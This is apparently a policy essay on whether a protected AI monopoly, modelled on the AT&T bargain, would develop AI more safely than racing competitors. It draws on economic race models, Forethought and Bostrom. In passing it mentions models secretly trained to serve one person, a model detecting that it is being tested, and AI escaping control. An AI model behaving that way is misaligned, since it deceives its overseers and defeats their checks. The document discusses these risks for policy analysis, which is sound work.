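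*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants in a simplified race repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices seemed to come partly from fear of falling behind and from what their opponent did, not only from a willingness to take risks. This supports the idea that a developer with a secure lead would take more care, though a company's board may behave differently from people risking a payment in an experiment.

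### When the race returns

The protected developer may still have competitors that American law doesn't reach, such as a foreign company or a group abroad that releases open-weight models. Suppose care would cost the developer a share *x* of its $100 billion market, because customers move to the follower while it runs extra tests. Speed would cost it nothing in customers but has a chance *p* of causing a disaster. The developer compares

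care: $100 billion × (1 − *x*)

speed: $100 billion × (1 − *p*)

and chooses speed whenever *x* is greater than *p*. With *p* at 10 percent, the results are:

| Follower | Business lost through care | Value of care | Value of speed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $100 billion | $90 billion | Care |
| Open-weight developer, well behind | 5% | $95 billion | $90 billion | Care |
| Foreign competitor, close behind | 30% | $70 billion | $90 billion | Speed |

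If the foreign competitor is also racing, with its own 10 percent chance of destroying everything, both values fall by a tenth and the developer's choice stays the same. Being careful would then cut the total risk only from 19 percent to 10 percent. *Information Hazards in AI Races* reaches a related result, that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser has more effect on safety. Protecting the leader therefore helps least when a careless follower could cause the disaster by itself.

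How much business a developer loses by being careful depends largely on its lead over competitors. It would lose little by spending six extra months on tests if it were eighteen months ahead, but a great deal if it were three months ahead. In August 2026, Schneier on Security put Chinese and open-source competitors only a few months behind. A merger of American developers would therefore allow only a short pause unless it lengthened that lead.

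Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a longer delay might be worth. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate the engineering of other AIs and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. It accepts another month of delay only if the reduction in danger is at least

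*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*N* is the number of developers, and *r* is the cost of waiting for income, 0.25 percent a month. *κ* measures how much a head start helps a developer win the market, and *π* is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three developers, none will wait unless the danger falls by about 8.3 percent a month. With one developer, the second term disappears and the threshold drops to 0.25 percent.

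| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing | 28 months | 53% |
| A common speed limit, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| A common speed limit, with no maximum delay | 69 months | 6% |

Gan takes the 75 percent assumption from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the other probabilities depend on it. When Gan instead assumes 25 percent for three racing developers, the common limit lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. The direction of the effect is more believable than the exact numbers.

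A single developer in this model would choose the same speed as several developers under the common limit, because both arrangements remove the reward for getting ahead. The safety gain therefore doesn't require a monopoly, but nearly all of it depends on taking more time. Reducing the risk to 6 percent takes 51 months longer than the race between three developers, while a one-year delay reduces it only to 47 percent. Gan leaves out foreign competitors, who could easily overtake an American industry in 51 months.

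Other economic models also suggest that competition can be dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing an industry among more firms moves resources from safety to speed, and that consolidation helps in some circumstances. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and giving those that remain enough support to pursue both safety and new capabilities. This is close to the AT&T bargain, although the same research finds merit in a cautious public project that competes with private developers.

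Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that companies may release AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, particularly if their technologies are similar. They may also wait too long, hoping to learn from a competitor's mistakes. A protected developer would have no domestic competitors to learn from.

### The case against a single developer

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a merger of all Western efforts to build AGI. The research group is very uncertain, but its best guess is that a merger would be "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. The merged project would work closely with the US government, perhaps more closely than a protected company would have to.

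Competition gives a developer a strong reason to sell its best models, since customers can go elsewhere if it doesn't. A monopoly could keep its most capable systems for itself and sell weaker ones. If AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, this would put everyone else at a growing disadvantage in business, research and politics.

Forethought is most worried about a coup. Someone inside the project could train its models to secretly serve a particular person, and few outsiders would have the skill to notice. With several developers, a competitor's engineers might find the hidden loyalty and would have a strong incentive to publicise it. A government that worked with only one developer would also depend on it more.

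Rules could limit the project's power, perhaps by allowing it only to train and test basic models and share them with many companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The 1982 settlement put similar limits on the Baby Bells, the local telephone companies that AT&T gave up. But Forethought points out that a later government could drop such rules, while a company with real competitors has to keep satisfying its customers.

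Power in AI is already concentrated. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI is dangerous but objects that a handful of companies are starting to decide who can work at the frontier. Going from four developers to one would still be a large change, because today a researcher who loses access to one developer's models can try another's, and an official who distrusts one company's safety claims can ask its competitors.

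Bostrom's model would also take away one of the government's strongest threats, nationalisation. To reassure investors, the government would promise not to nationalise AGI Corp, and the company could put data centres in several countries to make a seizure harder. AT&T made its 1913 promises while members of Congress were calling for public ownership of the wires. A government that gave up this threat and removed the company's competitors would depend almost entirely on ordinary regulation. Bostrom sees the company's independence as a safeguard because it would divide power between the company and the government, whereas nationalisation would give it all to the government. This is a good argument against nationalisation, but it gives less reason to think that one private company is safer than four.

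The effect on China is the hardest to predict. A single American project could pool the country's computing power and build a longer lead, which would let it slow down later. China might respond by combining its own developers and trying harder to steal American weights. A government that merged its industry to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues that a secret, centralised programme could start a militarised race that the United States might lose, since China can build power plants and data centres very quickly. The paper criticises a military project, so its argument applies less to a company that sells openly to the public.

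Bostrom proposes to reduce such rivalry by letting foreign governments and citizens buy shares in AGI Corp, up to perhaps 20 percent for any one country. These shareholders would profit if the company succeeded, but he accepts that this would not currently persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects.

It is also unclear whether a single project would better protect its model weights from theft. It would have more money for security, but it would attract more determined attackers. It might also employ more people in more buildings than the separate projects combined, which would give spies more ways to get in. The government could instead make every developer improve its security. If that cut each of the four developers' chance of a theft from 5 percent to 2 percent, the chance of at least one theft would fall from 18.5 percent to 7.8 percent.

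### What can the telephone record add?

AT&T had no foreign competitor for its American telephone customers, so it could delay a new product by ten years without losing them to a Japanese network. It held back the answering machine to protect its revenue, not the public. We can't infer from its monopoly whether an American AI developer would stay careful while a Chinese developer was catching up.

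AT&T's faults were also rarely catastrophic. When a switch failed, customers noticed, and engineers could repair it and improve the next design. The company had reason to keep its network reliable because working telephones brought in revenue and regulators let it recover the cost of sturdy equipment. Customers were less satisfied in the years after the break-up, which is some evidence that the old system provided good service. But a company can provide reliable service without showing restraint. An AI developer's model could be fast and always available, yet have been released before anyone knew whether it could help build a weapon.

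The Bell System handled one extremely dangerous technology when it ran the nuclear weapons laboratory at Sandia. But it did that work for the government and had no weapons business of its own to protect. Sandia is therefore better evidence of how a contractor behaves under close supervision than of how a company decides whether to release its own product.

Telephone history offers some support for the claim that competitors expose faults. Companies that AT&T had harmed, including MCI and the makers of the Hush-A-Phone and the Carterfone, brought many of the cases that showed regulators and courts how AT&T used its power. They were defending their own sales and mostly complained of unfair treatment, not danger, but they had the technical knowledge to show that AT&T had exaggerated some of its claims about protecting the network. If a protected AI developer called a competing product unsafe,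 or its own product safe, there might be nobody able to check.

Other industries give better evidence on whether companies can compete and still be careful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that drug companies compete intensely but rarely do so by cutting safety, because they need official approval and face lawsuits and lasting damage to their reputations if a drug causes harm. Airlines also compete, and in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, suggests judging AI as people judge airlines, by whether they run on time and don't crash. However, regulators of drugs and aircraft have an easier task because they can use clinical trials and long accident records, while an AI inspector may be testing a model that detects it is being tested.

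### Where the two sides disagree

Supporters and opponents of protection mostly agree that racing is dangerous, but they disagree about how dangerous it is and what else could stop it.

| Question | Evidence that would favour protecting one developer | Evidence that would favour keeping several |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a catastrophe from an AI that escapes control? | More capable models get harder to correct, despite better training | Safety methods keep working as models become more capable |
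| Can regulators make several developers careful? | Developers repeatedly evade tests and release limits | A regulator delays unsafe models at every leading company |
| How would China respond to a merger? | China stays far behind, or agrees to verified limits | China combines its own developers and catches up |
| Could anyone control the protected company? | A regulator blocks one of its products even though the armed forces want it | Officials waive its duties when they need its help |
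| Who can keep model weights safe? | Only the best-funded developer withstands skilled attackers | Several developers withstand the same attackers |

The disagreement about catastrophe is partly about probabilities. Forethought's authors put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many others do, so the danger of a coup weighs more heavily for them. Someone who started from Gan's 75 percent might accept considerable concentration of power to get a slower pace. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Gan's applies only if development goes ahead at full speed, but the gap is large enough to change the answer.

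The question about regulators probably matters most, because a common rule would avoid the dangers of a monopoly. In the example with two developers, a developer gains $22 billion by moving fast if its competitor is careful and $22.5 billion if it isn't. A $23 billion penalty would make care the better choice in both cases if the developer were certain to pay it. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be $46 billion, and a developer might doubt that the government would collect that much. Protecting one developer has the advantage of removing the reward for beating a domestic competitor, whether or not inspectors catch violations. Baxter similarly wanted to break up AT&T to remove its motive to misbehave.

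But a government that protected one developer would still have to keep out new competitors, stop people from using foreign open-weight models, and make sure the company didn't abuse its position. Protection is therefore most attractive if officials are too weak to supervise four developers but strong enough to control one very powerful company. That is possible, because one company is easier to inspect than four, but the company would also have more money and political influence to resist oversight with. Forethought had not seen a plan that it thought would reliably restrain a single project.

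Another reason to try common rules first is that Congress could still let the developers merge if the rules failed, whereas undoing a failed merger would mean separating research teams that had worked together for years. One risk of waiting is that a catastrophe could happen before anyone knew the rules had failed. The government could reduce that risk by deciding in advance which findings, such as a developer hiding a dangerous model from inspectors, would lead it to halt development at every company while it considered a merger.
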